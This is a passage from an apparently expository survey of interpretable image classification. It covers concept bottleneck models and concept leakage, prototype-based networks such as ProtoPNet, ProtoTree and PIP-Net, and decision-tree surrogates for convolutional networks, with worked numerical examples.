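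*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) describes how a label-free bottleneck works. A language model lists concepts for the classes, and a filter removes the unsuitable ones. A new layer on top of a frozen network then learns to reproduce CLIP's scores for each concept and image. Finally, a linear classifier with few non-zero weights predicts the class from these scores. Post-hoc bottlenecks also keep a trained network, and extract the concepts from its representation.

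*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method for illustrated news articles. The language model Claude 4.5 Sonnet listed concepts that distinguish the news categories, CLIP scored the pictures, and a text-similarity model scored the abstracts. The resulting model classified 98.1% of articles correctly, compared with 98.5% for a version without the bottleneck.

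Training units on CLIP scores instead of labelled images weakens the link between a unit and its name. A unit named "hooked beak" is trained to reproduce CLIP's score for that phrase, and Park notes that CLIP may not reflect what is present in an individual image. The scores are also continuous, so a person who can see that the beak is hooked has no obvious number to enter as a correction. Researchers can check the units only against the same CLIP scores, unless they label some images.

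The generated lists are also often incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, points out that label-free models are still less accurate than ordinary networks, which implies that their concepts leave out some information in the image. The approach also requires concepts that people can put into words and a vision-language model that covers the field, which rules out some specialised tasks.

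### How a concept score can reveal the class

A joint model might give every photograph of bird species A a score of 0.10 for "red wings" and every photograph of species B a score of 0.30, though neither species has red wings. Both scores are below 0.5, so the model correctly classifies the concept as absent, and its concept accuracy is 100%. But the class predictor can learn to assign scores below 0.2 to A and scores above 0.2 to B.

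The explanation for both answers is then "no red wings", which can't be why they differ. If someone corrects 0.30 to the true value of 0, the model changes its answer from B, which was right, to A.

This is called leakage, and it has two forms. In task leakage, a concept score contains more information about the class than the true concept does, as in the example. In inter-concept leakage, it contains more information about another concept than the true concept does, as would happen if the scores of 0.10 and 0.30 depended on whether the bird had a black crown.

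Joint training encourages leakage because any extra information in the scores lowers the class loss, while raising the concept loss only slightly as long as the scores stay on the correct side of 0.5. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the class predictor removes the difference between 0.10 and 0.30. Researchers call models that round the scores "hard" and those that pass on the raw probabilities "soft".

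### The early demonstrations

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used saliency maps to examine bottleneck models for birds and knee X-rays. A concept unit could be highly accurate and still rely on irrelevant features. The randomisation tests showed that saliency maps are not very reliable, but later experiments found leakage without using them.

Mahinpei and colleagues ruled out joint training as the only cause. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a concept encoder with two outputs, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every image. They then froze the encoder and trained a class predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using only these two scores. True concept labels would give 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, but the model reached 69%.

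The encoder was not trained on the odd-even task. Its scores still leaked information because a probability reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and a 9 lies closer to that boundary than a 0 does. The scores therefore preserve part of the layout of the data, which the class predictor can use.

Another of their experiments left out a concept needed for the task. Three independent properties are each present half of the time, and the class is 1 if at least two are present. A model given only two of the properties can determine the class only when both are present or both are absent, which gives it an AUROC of 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck with units for only those two properties reached 0.999, so the two units' scores must also have carried information about the third property. Adding a spare unit for the missing property did not solve this, because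 the unit did not reliably learn it.

Hard concepts are a fairly effective remedy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found that, on artificial data whose concepts carry no information about the class, accuracy was high with soft concepts and near 0.5 with hard ones. But Mahinpei and colleagues warn that a moderate number of hard concepts, even meaningless random ones, can together capture more about the data than expected.

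### Measuring leakage

Two concept bottleneck models can have the same accuracy and very different amounts of leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained two models on images of simple 3D shapes. Both predicted every concept and class correctly. The researchers then gave each model's class predictor the true concepts instead of the predicted ones, and compared its accuracy with that of a class predictor trained on true concepts. One model did just as well. The other, trained with a λ ten times smaller, was 67 percentage points less accurate.

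They therefore measure leakage directly, using mutual information I and entropy H, the same quantities as in the loss for part filters. For concept i, the concepts-task leakage (CTL) is

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y)).

In the example with species A and B, suppose that both are equally common, so that H(y) is 1 bit. The true concept is always 0 and reveals nothing, while the score reveals the species completely. CTL is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible value. The measure for inter-concept leakage (ICL) compares pairs of concepts in the same way:

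ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Subtracting the second term matters because real concepts are correlated. For example, black wings and a black tail predict each other in nature, so only predictability beyond that natural level counts as leakage.

Parisini and colleagues checked these measures against the accuracy lost when all concepts are corrected. The correlation with CTL was between 0.49 and 0.84 in eight settings, including 0.72 for the CUB birds and 0.49 for skin lesions. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, trains extra networks to predict each concept from the scores of the others. Its correlations on the same two datasets were 0.44 and −0.06, and it indicated leakage even in hard models, which have none by construction.

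CTL examines one score at a time, so it can miss information that only a combination of scores reveals. It may also be zero for a score that has lost some information about its own concept and gained some about the class.

Parisini and colleagues found more leakage when λ was small, when the scores could carry more information than the labels, when the list of concepts was incomplete, and when the class predictor had the wrong form. Raising λ reduced leakage until it levelled off above zero. At very high values of λ, training began to put too little weight on predicting the class.

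By 2026, both tests and training methods used CTL. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare five designs trained with concept labels. Soft concepts leaked more than hard ones, but models with hard concepts were often less accurate at predicting the class and difficult to train. Models that aimed for higher concept accuracy leaked less. The benchmark also uses heat maps to check whether the evidence for a concept lies on the part of the image that shows it. The results were consistently weak, though this may be partly due to the heat maps themselves.

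Moreau and colleagues turned CTL into a training loss by squaring the difference inside the brackets and estimating it with smooth curves, which gradient descent requires. In their models the two kinds of leakage rose and fell together, so they penalised only task leakage, which greatly reduced leakage overall. But the scores they treat as true concepts come from CLIP and a text model, so a low CTL means that a unit adds little to those scores, whatever the scores represent. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports less leakage with a more general penalty on how much information passes from the image into the concepts.

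### Whether leakage does harm

Parisini and colleagues argue that leakage can make a model unsafe to use, and give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies. Its concepts describe the tissue, such as the tumour's grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. During training, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade then also overwrites those signs, and the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to the grade.

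Espinosa Zarlenga takes the same situation as an argument for leakage. Lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, and a model that sees only the listed concepts has to be inaccurate. What matters is where the extra information sits. Leakage is benign, on this view, under two conditions. The model must keep all the information about the class that the list omits (sufficiency), and the information about each listed concept must sit in the part that a correction overwrites (localisation). To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the class error after all the concepts have been replaced with their true values:

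L_int = L_Y(f(g(x) with every concept set to its true value), y).

The main test used the CUB birds with only 22 concepts. A strict, independently trained model classified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A hybrid model with the same 22 concept units and 500 free units reached 73.3%. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well. Correcting the hybrid's concepts also improved its performance.

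Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights that each model used for a species. The hybrid and the strict model shared 4.3 of the five on average. Two strict models trained from different random starts shared 4.5, and a hybrid trained without L_int shared only 2.0 with the strict model. The paper concludes that the usual measures give no reason to call the leaky model less interpretable, and that a partial explanation is still useful.

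The comparison shows that the named concepts kept their role, but not how much of each answer they account for, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones, and most of the 26-point gain must come from information that the 22 concepts lack. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions when the list is incomplete. But a strict model with hard concepts computes its answer only from the list, so the list explains that answer completely, even when the answer is wrong. The list explains the hybrid's answers less completely, although those answers are better.

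The two sides are also partly discussing different designs. A hybrid can hold much of the extra information in units that are visibly unnamed. In the example of 0.10 and 0.30, the unit named "red wings" carries the extra information, so a reader of the explanation cannot tell it is there.

Good results after corrections don't rule out leakage either. Concept embedding models, for example, represent each concept with two vectors computed from the image, ĉ⁺ for "present" and ĉ⁻ for "absent", and pass on the mixture p·ĉ⁺ + (1 − p)·ĉ⁻, where p is the predicted probability of the concept. A correction sets p to 1 or 0 and so selects one of the vectors, but that vector still contains whatever else the encoder put there. Parisini and colleagues found that embedding models with more leakage could even respond better to corrections.

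### When correcting only some concepts makes things worse

A person using a model with hundreds of concepts will correct a few of them at most, so performance after all of them have been corrected is a poor guide to ordinary use. Correcting only some concepts can make a prediction worse if their errors had cancelled out. Suppose a class predictor computes s = 2c₁ − 2c₂ and answers "sparrow" if s is above −1. Both concepts are present in the photograph, but the encoder gives each a score of 0.2 instead of 1, so s is 0 and the answer is correct. If someone corrects only the second concept, s becomes 0.4 − 2 = −1.6 and the answer is wrong. Correcting the first as well brings s back to 0 and restores the correct answer.

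Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, studied how often this happens. Their group includes researchers from both sides of the debate, Espinosa Zarlenga and Christopher Banerji. They first proved that the two conditions for benign leakage are not enough. Even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly, correcting concepts can increase the error by any amount. Corrections change the named scores but not the free units, which can produce combinations on which the class predictor was never trained.

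They then trained hybrid models on the CUB birds with 80 different lists of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 increased the average class loss by 0.0198 without any special loss, but decreased it by 0.0019 with L_int. Even with L_int, in 91.2% of the orders the model did worse at some point than with no corrections.

To prevent this, Verghese and colleagues added a penalty for every single correction that increases the loss:

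L_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it).

This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average worst increase in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout. These are averages over many photographs, and the increases are small, so a typical partial correction does little damage. The risk grows as the list of concepts leaves out more of what the task needs. The person making the correction can't tell from the concept scores how much is missing.

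Park addresses a different weakness, which is that correcting one concept normally leaves related ones unchanged. The model has several hidden types of appearance, each with its own probabilities for the concepts, and a correction makes the types that agree with it more likely. For example, if two types are equally likely, and a black crown and a black throat each have a probability of 0.9 in one type and 0.1 in the other, the predicted probability of a black throat is 0.5. Once a person confirms the black crown, the types have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the probability of a black throat rises to 0.9·0.9 + 0.1·0.1 = 0.82.

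This model's class predictor receives only hard concepts, and Park found no leakage. The model classified 72.4% of the CUB birds correctly, compared with 67.3% for an ordinary hard bottleneck and 67.5% for a soft one. It also gained more from corrections than the alternatives on all four datasets tested. For a bird with a black crown and a pale throat, however, the update after correcting the crown goes in the wrong direction until someone corrects the throat too.

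## Layers that compare image patches with learned examples

A concept bottleneck needs a list of named concepts, but many visual details have no convenient name. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) used examples instead. Their prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, needs only class labels for training. It compares parts of an image with parts of training photographs and adds up the similarities to get class scores. Its explanation for classifying a bird might be that the head looks like the head of a red-bellied woodpecker in a training photograph.

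### From patches to a class score

ProtoPNet takes the convolutional layers of an ordinary network and adds two layers of 1×1 filters. For a bird photograph, these produce a 7×7 grid with one vector of 128 to 512 values at each position. Each of these 49 vectors represents a patch of the image. A prototype is a learned vector of the same length. The network classifies an image as follows:

1. Compute the patch vectors z.
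2. For each prototype p, compute the squared distance to every patch, d² = ‖z − p‖².
3. Convert each distance into a similarity, s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a small positive constant. The similarity is high when d² is near 0 and approaches 0 as the distance grows.
4. Keep the highest similarity for each prototype.
5. Multiply these similarities by weights and add them up to get a score for each class.

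Suppose an image has three patches and ε is 0.01. Prototype 1 is the head of species A, and prototype 2 is the wing of species B.

| | Head | Wing | Sky | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance to prototype 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 4 | |
| Similarity to prototype 1 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Squared distance to prototype 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | |
| Similarity to prototype 2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

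If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the other, species A scores 3.0 − 0.5·1.6 = 2.2 and species B scores 1.6 − 0.5·3.0 = 0.1. The network classifies the image as species A, mainly because the head in the image resembles the head in one of A's prototypes.

The real network has ten prototypes for each of the 200 species in CUB. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, it computed a similarity of 6.499 between the bird's head and a head prototype, and 4.392 between its wing and a wing prototype.

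As in a class activation map, the final sum is exact, so the explanation contains the numbers that the network used. But the distances come from a deep stack of ordinary layers, which remain unexplained. The picture of a matched patch is approximate. Chen and colleagues draw it by enlarging the similarity map to the size of the image and putting a box around the top 5% of values, but pixels outside the box can affect the similarity too.

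### Learning the prototypes

Training has three stages. In the first, the last layer's weights stay fixed at 1 and −0.5 while the convolutional layers and prototypes learn together. The loss is the classification error plus λ₁·Clst + λ₂·Sep, where, for n training images,

Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖² over the patches of image i and the prototypes of its own class,

Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖² over the patches of image i and the prototypes of all other classes.

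The clustering loss, Clst, pulls at least one patch of each image towards a prototype of the right class. The separation loss, Sep, pushes all patches away from the prototypes of other classes. If the image in the example belongs to species A, it contributes 0.04 to Clst and −0.25 to Sep. Moving the wing patch away from prototype 2 until the squared distance is 1 would lower the Sep contribution to −1.

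The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training images of its class. Each prototype is then the network's encoding of a real patch that can be shown to a user. Chen and colleagues prove that if the prototypes move only slightly, this step does not change correct predictions made with enough confidence.

The last stage refits only the final layer's weights, with a penalty that pushes the negative ones towards zero. Without this penalty, the network could rely too much on reasoning such as "this is species B because it does not look like species A".

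The table shows accuracy on CUB photographs cropped to the bird.

| Network | Unmodified | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

The prototype layer raised the accuracy of the VGG networks but lowered that of the ResNets by more than three points. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but tripled the number of prototypes to inspect. On uncropped photographs, three single networks reached only 72.7% to 75.7%, and their combination reached 80.8%.

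### Arranging the prototypes in a tree

People can't read 2,000 comparisons for every prediction, so several successors reduce the number of prototypes or change how the network uses them. According to the survey *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), for example, ProtoPShare lets classes share prototypes, and Deformable ProtoPNet lets the parts of a prototype shift to fit the image.

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduces ProtoTree, which places one prototype at each node of a binary tree. If d is the distance from the prototype to the nearest image patch, the image goes right with probability exp(−d) and left with probability 1 − exp(−d). The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. For example, if the probability of going right is 0.9 at the first prototype and 0.2 at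 the second, the leaf for "first present, second absent" gets 0.9·0.8 = 0.72. The prediction is the average of the class probabilities stored in the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf.

After pruning, the tree for CUB had about 202 prototypes and an accuracy of 82.2%, compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet. ProtoTree had an advantage in this comparison because it used a larger ResNet, pretrained on photographs of plants and animals instead of ImageNet. On 196 car models, where both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, the difference was half a percentage point.

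At test time, following only the most probable path through the tree, which contains 8.3 prototypes on average, gave the same answer as using the whole tree for 99.9% of images. A short path can also show when a tree relies on the background rather than the bird. One tree used a green leaf to tell a grey catbird from a black tern, which is usually photographed against sky or water.

### Patches that only the network finds similar

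A prototype explanation assumes that patches the network treats as similar also look similar to the user. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that this does not always hold, because two patches can be close in feature space without looking alike, or look alike without being close in feature space.

For the first case, Hoffmann and colleagues altered photographs by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, too little for people to notice. They used gradients to find changes that would lower a prototype's similarity at its original match and raise it elsewhere. In one example, a head prototype then matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head, although the network still named the species correctly. They tried to move the match of any of the five strongest prototypes in each of 200 photographs, and succeeded for 99.5% of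 the photographs with a ResNet-18 and 93.0% with a ResNet-34.

For the reverse case, they applied strong JPEG compression to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species. Three ProtoPNets trained on this mixture were 80% to 82% accurate when the test photographs of the same species were also compressed, but only 45% to 50% accurate on the original test photographs. Removing the compression also sharply reduced the photographs' similarity to the prototypes that had matched them best. The networks had learned to use compression artefacts to identify species, but their explanations still showed one bird's head beside another's.

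The second experiment is more worrying because the problem can arise without anyone attacking the network. Photographs from different hospitals or cameras could differ in a similar way. A matched pair of patches shows where the network found a resemblance, but not whether colour, shape or an artefact produced it.

Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial noise is a known weakness of neural networks, and present their work as a call for caution. They also tested remedies. Training on deliberately perturbed images reduced the success rate of the first attack on ResNet-18 from 99.5% to 34.0%, but also reduced accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3%. Compressing random training images from all species left accuracy at 75% to 78% on both kinds of test photograph, and made the similarities more stable, though not completely.

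Another response is to explain why an image patch resembles a prototype. *This Looks Like That, Because… Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) measures how much different visual characteristics contributed to a match, which can reveal a misleading prototype.

### What people made of the explanations

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people judge a network's predictions. It ran 19 studies, each with 50 online participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning. The studies compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with two heat map methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, and in most cases hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

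In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the correct one. These are the results for birds. The last column covers photographs that the model classified correctly, and guessing would give 25%.

| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct choice among four |
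|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. They believed the fewest with ProtoPNet, but individual results varied widely, so the ranking is uncertain. Grad-CAM did best on the distinction task when the model was right. When the model was wrong, participants picked the correct class only 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet. Kim and colleagues did not report this figure for the prototype models.

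Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. Their ratings were almost unrelated to ProtoTree's similarity scores, with a correlation of 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, neither statistically significant. The gap that Hoffmann and colleagues described therefore also appears in unaltered photographs.

The study left ProtoPNet's similarity scores and weights out of the explanations it showed participants. For ProtoTree, it asked them to decide only the last two steps, because the whole path had overwhelmed participants in pilot studies. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes the omission of the scores and adds that people are unreliable when rating vague qualities on a fine scale. Scores might have helped participants, but the wrong-prediction figures do not depend on the similarity ratings.

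Despite these results, participants valued explanations. They said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones.

### Training prototypes to match what people see

In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) attribute the similarity gap to older training losses, which assume that images of one class share the same parts. In their example, each picture in a class contains either a sun or a dog. A network could satisfy these losses with a single prototype for both, because that is enough to classify the pictures.

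PIP-Net therefore learns what counts as similar before it sees any class labels. It treats each channel of the top convolutional layer as a prototype and applies a softmax across the channels, so that the values at each position sum to 1. Training makes two altered copies of an image, which a person would still recognise as showing the same thing, and rewards the network for assigning the same prototype to matching patches. If z′ and z″ are the values for a patch in the two copies, the loss is

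L_A = −average of log(z′·z″) over all positions.

With two prototypes, if a patch has the values (0.9, 0.1) in both copies, the product is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the second copy gives (0.1, 0.9), the product is 0.18 and the loss is 1.71. Another loss requires every prototype to appear somewhere in each batch, because otherwise the network could assign all patches to one prototype.

A final layer with sparse, non-negative weights then adds up the evidence for each class. If no prototype matches, every score stays near zero and the model can return no class. A PIP-Net for classifying cats and dogs, set to accept 95% of pet photographs, accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs.

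On CUB, a PIP-Net built on a small ConvNeXt reached 84.3% accuracy and used about four prototypes to explain its chosen class. Nauta and colleagues measured each prototype's purity, meaning how often the ten patches that matched it best contained the same body part. Purity averaged 93% for PIP-Net, 46% for ProtoPNet and 14% for ProtoTree. ProtoTree's explanations were short, but many of its prototypes evidently mixed different parts. With a ResNet-50, PIP-Net's purity was 65%, so much of its advantage came from the newer ConvNeXt.

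Measuring purity does not resolve Hoffmann and colleagues' objection, because ten patches can all show heads even if the network matched them by an artefact they share.

### Prototype networks in 2025 and 2026

Redundant and inconsistent prototypes remained a problem. Zhu, Fan and colleagues wrote in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) that prototypes usually focus on repetitive concepts. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets users correct an inconsistent prototype by sorting its patches into two concepts, which the method then separates. Its user study had 54 participants.

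*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces learned prototypes with fixed axes. The network reserves a few channels for each class, makes all channels compete at every position through a softmax, and keeps each channel's maximum. Each class has an ideal pattern, with equal activity in all its own channels and none in the others. The network chooses the class whose pattern is closest in direction to the vector of maxima. Training takes one stage and needs only the classification loss. Carretero and colleagues report higher accuracy than the unmodified CNNs. But because the fixed axes don't encode training patches, the explanation shows which image regions contributed to the decision without a stored example to compare them with.

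*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) keeps the learned prototypes and applies them to the vision transformer DINOv2, whose weights stay unchanged. The model assigns each position in an image to exactly one of 1,024 prototypes and uses at most 16 prototypes per image. For each one used, it adds a code for how that part looks, such as the type of wheel. A small transformer then reconstructs DINOv2's summary of the image from this description alone. A linear classifier on the reconstruction was 83.2% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% for DINOv2 itself, and 89.4% on CUB, compared with 90.4%.

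In a study, 120 participants chose which of four regions in a new image corresponded to a prototype. They were correct 69% of the time with DisParQ and 60% with PIP-Net. However, DisParQ's parts carry only some of the information, since accuracy fell by 12.2 points without the appearance codes. The transformer that combines the parts is also harder to follow than ProtoPNet's weighted sum, so Pardyl and colleagues measure each part's contribution by removing it and running the transformer again.

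## Decision trees that stand in for the network

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests. Each inner node holds one test, whose result determines the branch to follow, and the leaf at the end of the path gives the answer. The tests along the path serve as the explanation. ProtoTree builds such a tree into the network. Other methods build a tree to stand in for all or part of an existing CNN. Some of these trees only copy the network's answers, while others summarise how it uses its filters, and this difference greatly affects what they can reveal about the inner layers.

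### Copying the answers

Trees learn poorly from images. Every test splits the training data, so the lower nodes get few examples and overfit. Frosst and Hinton got around this with distillation, which trains a simpler model on the predictions of a larger one. Predictions are more informative than labels. A badly written 3 is labelled only "3", but a network might give it a probability of 0.7 of being a 3 and 0.3 of being an 8. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) traces distillation to TREPAN, a 1995 method for extracting trees from neural networks.

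In the soft decision tree of Frosst and Hinton, node i has a filter wᵢ as large as the whole image and a bias bᵢ. An image x takes the right branch with probability

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ),

and the left branch otherwise. A larger β makes the decisions sharper. Each leaf ℓ stores a fixed probability Q_ℓ(k) for every class k, which does not depend on the image. Gradient descent adjusts all the filters, biases and leaves together to minimise

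L = −Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x) Σₖ Tₖ log Q_ℓ(k),

where P_ℓ(x) is the probability of reaching leaf ℓ and T is the target, a mixture of the true label and the network's prediction. (The paper prints another logarithm around the sum, which would be undefined because the sum is negative.)

For example, in a tree with one inner node, an image with the target (0.7, 0.3) for "3" and "8" might go right with probability 0.9, to a leaf that stores (0.8, 0.2), and left with probability 0.1, to a leaf that stores (0.1, 0.9). The right leaf has a cross-entropy of 0.64 and the left one 1.64, so the loss is 0.9·0.64 + 0.1·1.64 = 0.74. Training can lower the loss by sending the image right more often or by moving the right leaf closer to (0.7, 0.3).

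Some nodes tended to get stuck sending every image down the same branch, so Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for uneven splits. The penalty halves at each level down the tree, because a node near the bottom handles only a few classes, and an uneven split may be appropriate there.

The tree's prediction comes from the most probable leaf. At a depth of 8, the explanation is the 8 filters on the path to that leaf, out of 255 in the tree. Averaging over all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but the explanation would then involve every filter. Some filters are readable. In a smaller tree, one node near the bottom separates 3s from 8s, and its filter detects strokes in the two places where they would close a 3 into an 8.

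On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a tree of depth 8 reached at most 94.45% accuracy when trained on the labels alone. Adding a CNN's predictions raised this to 96.76%, about halfway to the CNN's own 99.21%. This distillation also raised accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60% for predicting the outcome of Connect 4 games, and from 78.0% to 81.0% for recognising letters from numerical measurements. The letter result was still far below the 95.9% of the networks that supplied the predictions.

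Frosst and Hinton do not report fidelity, but these accuracies also limit it. On MNIST, the tree and the CNN must disagree on at least 99.21 − 96.76 = 2.45% of the images. They can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens on at most 3.24 + 0.79 = 4.03% of the images. Fidelity is therefore between 96.0% and 97.6%. On the letters, it is at most 85.1%.

Even a tree that matched the CNN's outputs perfectly would not explain its inner layers. The tree compares the pixels with templates the size of the image, and none of its nodes corresponds to a convolutional filter or a feature map. Training used only the CNN's outputs, so two networks with the same outputs would produce the same tree, even if their inner layers differed. The original AlexNet and the randomly rotated version from the Network Dissection experiments are such a pair.

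Frosst and Hinton avoid this problem by using the tree itself to make the predictions. The filters along the path then show exactly how the tree reached its answer. On MNIST, the tree is 2.45 percentage points less accurate than the network.

### Agreement depends on the test images

Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines disagreement as the average of (g(x) − f(x))² over a stated distribution of inputs, where f is the model's predicted probability and g is the surrogate's. The measure requires the model's predictions but not its internals.

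*AtomEx* (2026) shows how much the choice of inputs can matter. It replaces a vision transformer's decision about one class with a scorecard that adds up whole-number points for image features. The scorecard agreed with the transformer on 99% of images, but most of those images were unrelated to the class. Agreement was lower on images from the most similar classes. For example, the scorecard labeled some basset hounds and Walker hounds as beagles when the transformer had not, because their faces resembled a beagle's. The explanation for such an image describes the scorecard's mistake, not the transformer's decision.

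A surrogate can also lose the accuracy that makes a network worth using. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to networks that predict numbers. Some surrogates closely matched the networks' outputs but predicted the real outcomes less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data.

One remedy is to also test agreement inside the network. *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks* (2024) measures how often an explanation predicts the same class as the network and how often the features of one layer correctly predict a feature in the next. A soft decision tree could do well only on the first measure.

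### Trees that match exactly

Every ReLU network has a decision tree that computes exactly the same function. In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin (2022) builds this tree so that each node tests whether one ReLU is active. Once it is known which ReLUs are active, the network reduces to a linear function, which the leaf stores. The construction covers convolutions and skip connections, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves the equivalence for feedforward networks.

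The two-pixel network from the first section, y = 2·ReLU(q − p) + ReLU(p − q) + 1, has two ReLUs, so its decision tree could have up to four leaves. If q > p, only the first ReLU is active and y = −2p + 2q + 1. If p > q, only the second is active and y = p − q + 1. If p = q, both are inactive and both formulas give 1, so the tree needs only one test, whether q > p.

The tree can be informative for a network this small. Aytekin trained such a network to compute x² and reduced its tree from 16 leaves to 5 by removing impossible paths. The remaining rules showed that the network had not learned that x² is symmetric, and that it followed a straight line for every x above 1, so its error had to grow as x increased.

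With n ReLUs, however, there can be up to 2ⁿ leaves. Aytekin points out that 64 filters in the first layer already give at least 2⁶⁴ branches. A CNN also applies each filter at many positions, so the first layer of VGG-16 computes 64·224·224, or about 3.2 million, ReLUs. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) uses the same exponential relation to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves using only M neurons.

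In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) build only the branches that training examples follow, and add others when new inputs need them. On small tabular datasets, the running time grew roughly as the number of neurons to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, compared with a power of about 19 for an earlier algorithm. They estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take 3 to 30 minutes but up to 630 GB of memory. Their theory covers CNNs, but they expect image tasks to remain difficult at scale.

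The resulting trees are also hard to read, because each test weighs many inputs at once. Monke and colleagues therefore summarise a leaf by its weights g and the products of g and the input. For a single image, one backward pass provides the same linear account. Two photographs will rarely activate the same ReLUs out of millions, so an exact tree for an image network would probably need almost one leaf per photograph. A readable tree therefore has to merge leaves, which makes it less exact.

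### Grouping images by how the network uses its filters

In *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, Zhang and colleagues start with one leaf per image and merge the leaves whose linear weights are similar. They work from the top convolutional layer, after training it with the filter loss so that each filter responds mainly to one object part. The network decides whether an image belongs to one category, such as birds, and the tree covers the training images of that category:

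1. For each image, reduce the feature map of every filter to one number, and its gradients to one weight. This gives vectors x and g with y ≈ g·x + b, where y is the class score. Scale g to length 1, and adjust y and b to match.
2. Place every image directly under the root as a leaf with its own g.
3. Merge two nodes into a new one that covers the images of both. Its g is the unit vector with the highest total cosine similarity to the vectors of those images. For two images with (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0), it is about (0.71, 0.71, 0).
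4. Choose which filters the new node keeps. If α is a list of ones and zeros and w = α∘g (the entry-by-entry product), choose α and b to minimise the average of (w·x + b − y)² over the node's images, plus λ times the number of filters kept.
5. Repeat with the pair of nodes whose merger most improves the objective, relative to the number of images involved. Stop when no merger improves it.

The objective rewards a tree that gives images of the category higher scores than other images, and subtracts a penalty for each node directly under the root. The search is greedy, so it may miss a better tree that requires a worse merger at an earlier step.

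To explain a new image, one computes its g from the network and moves down the tree, at each step choosing the child whose w is closest in direction to g. The filters' contributions are then w∘x. Suppose the node has w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) for a head filter, a feet filter and a torso filter, and the image has x = (2, 1, 3). The contributions are 1.2, 0.8 and 0, so 60% comes from the head and 40% from the feet. The torso filter is the most active but contributes nothing, because the fully connected layers don't use it for this group of images.

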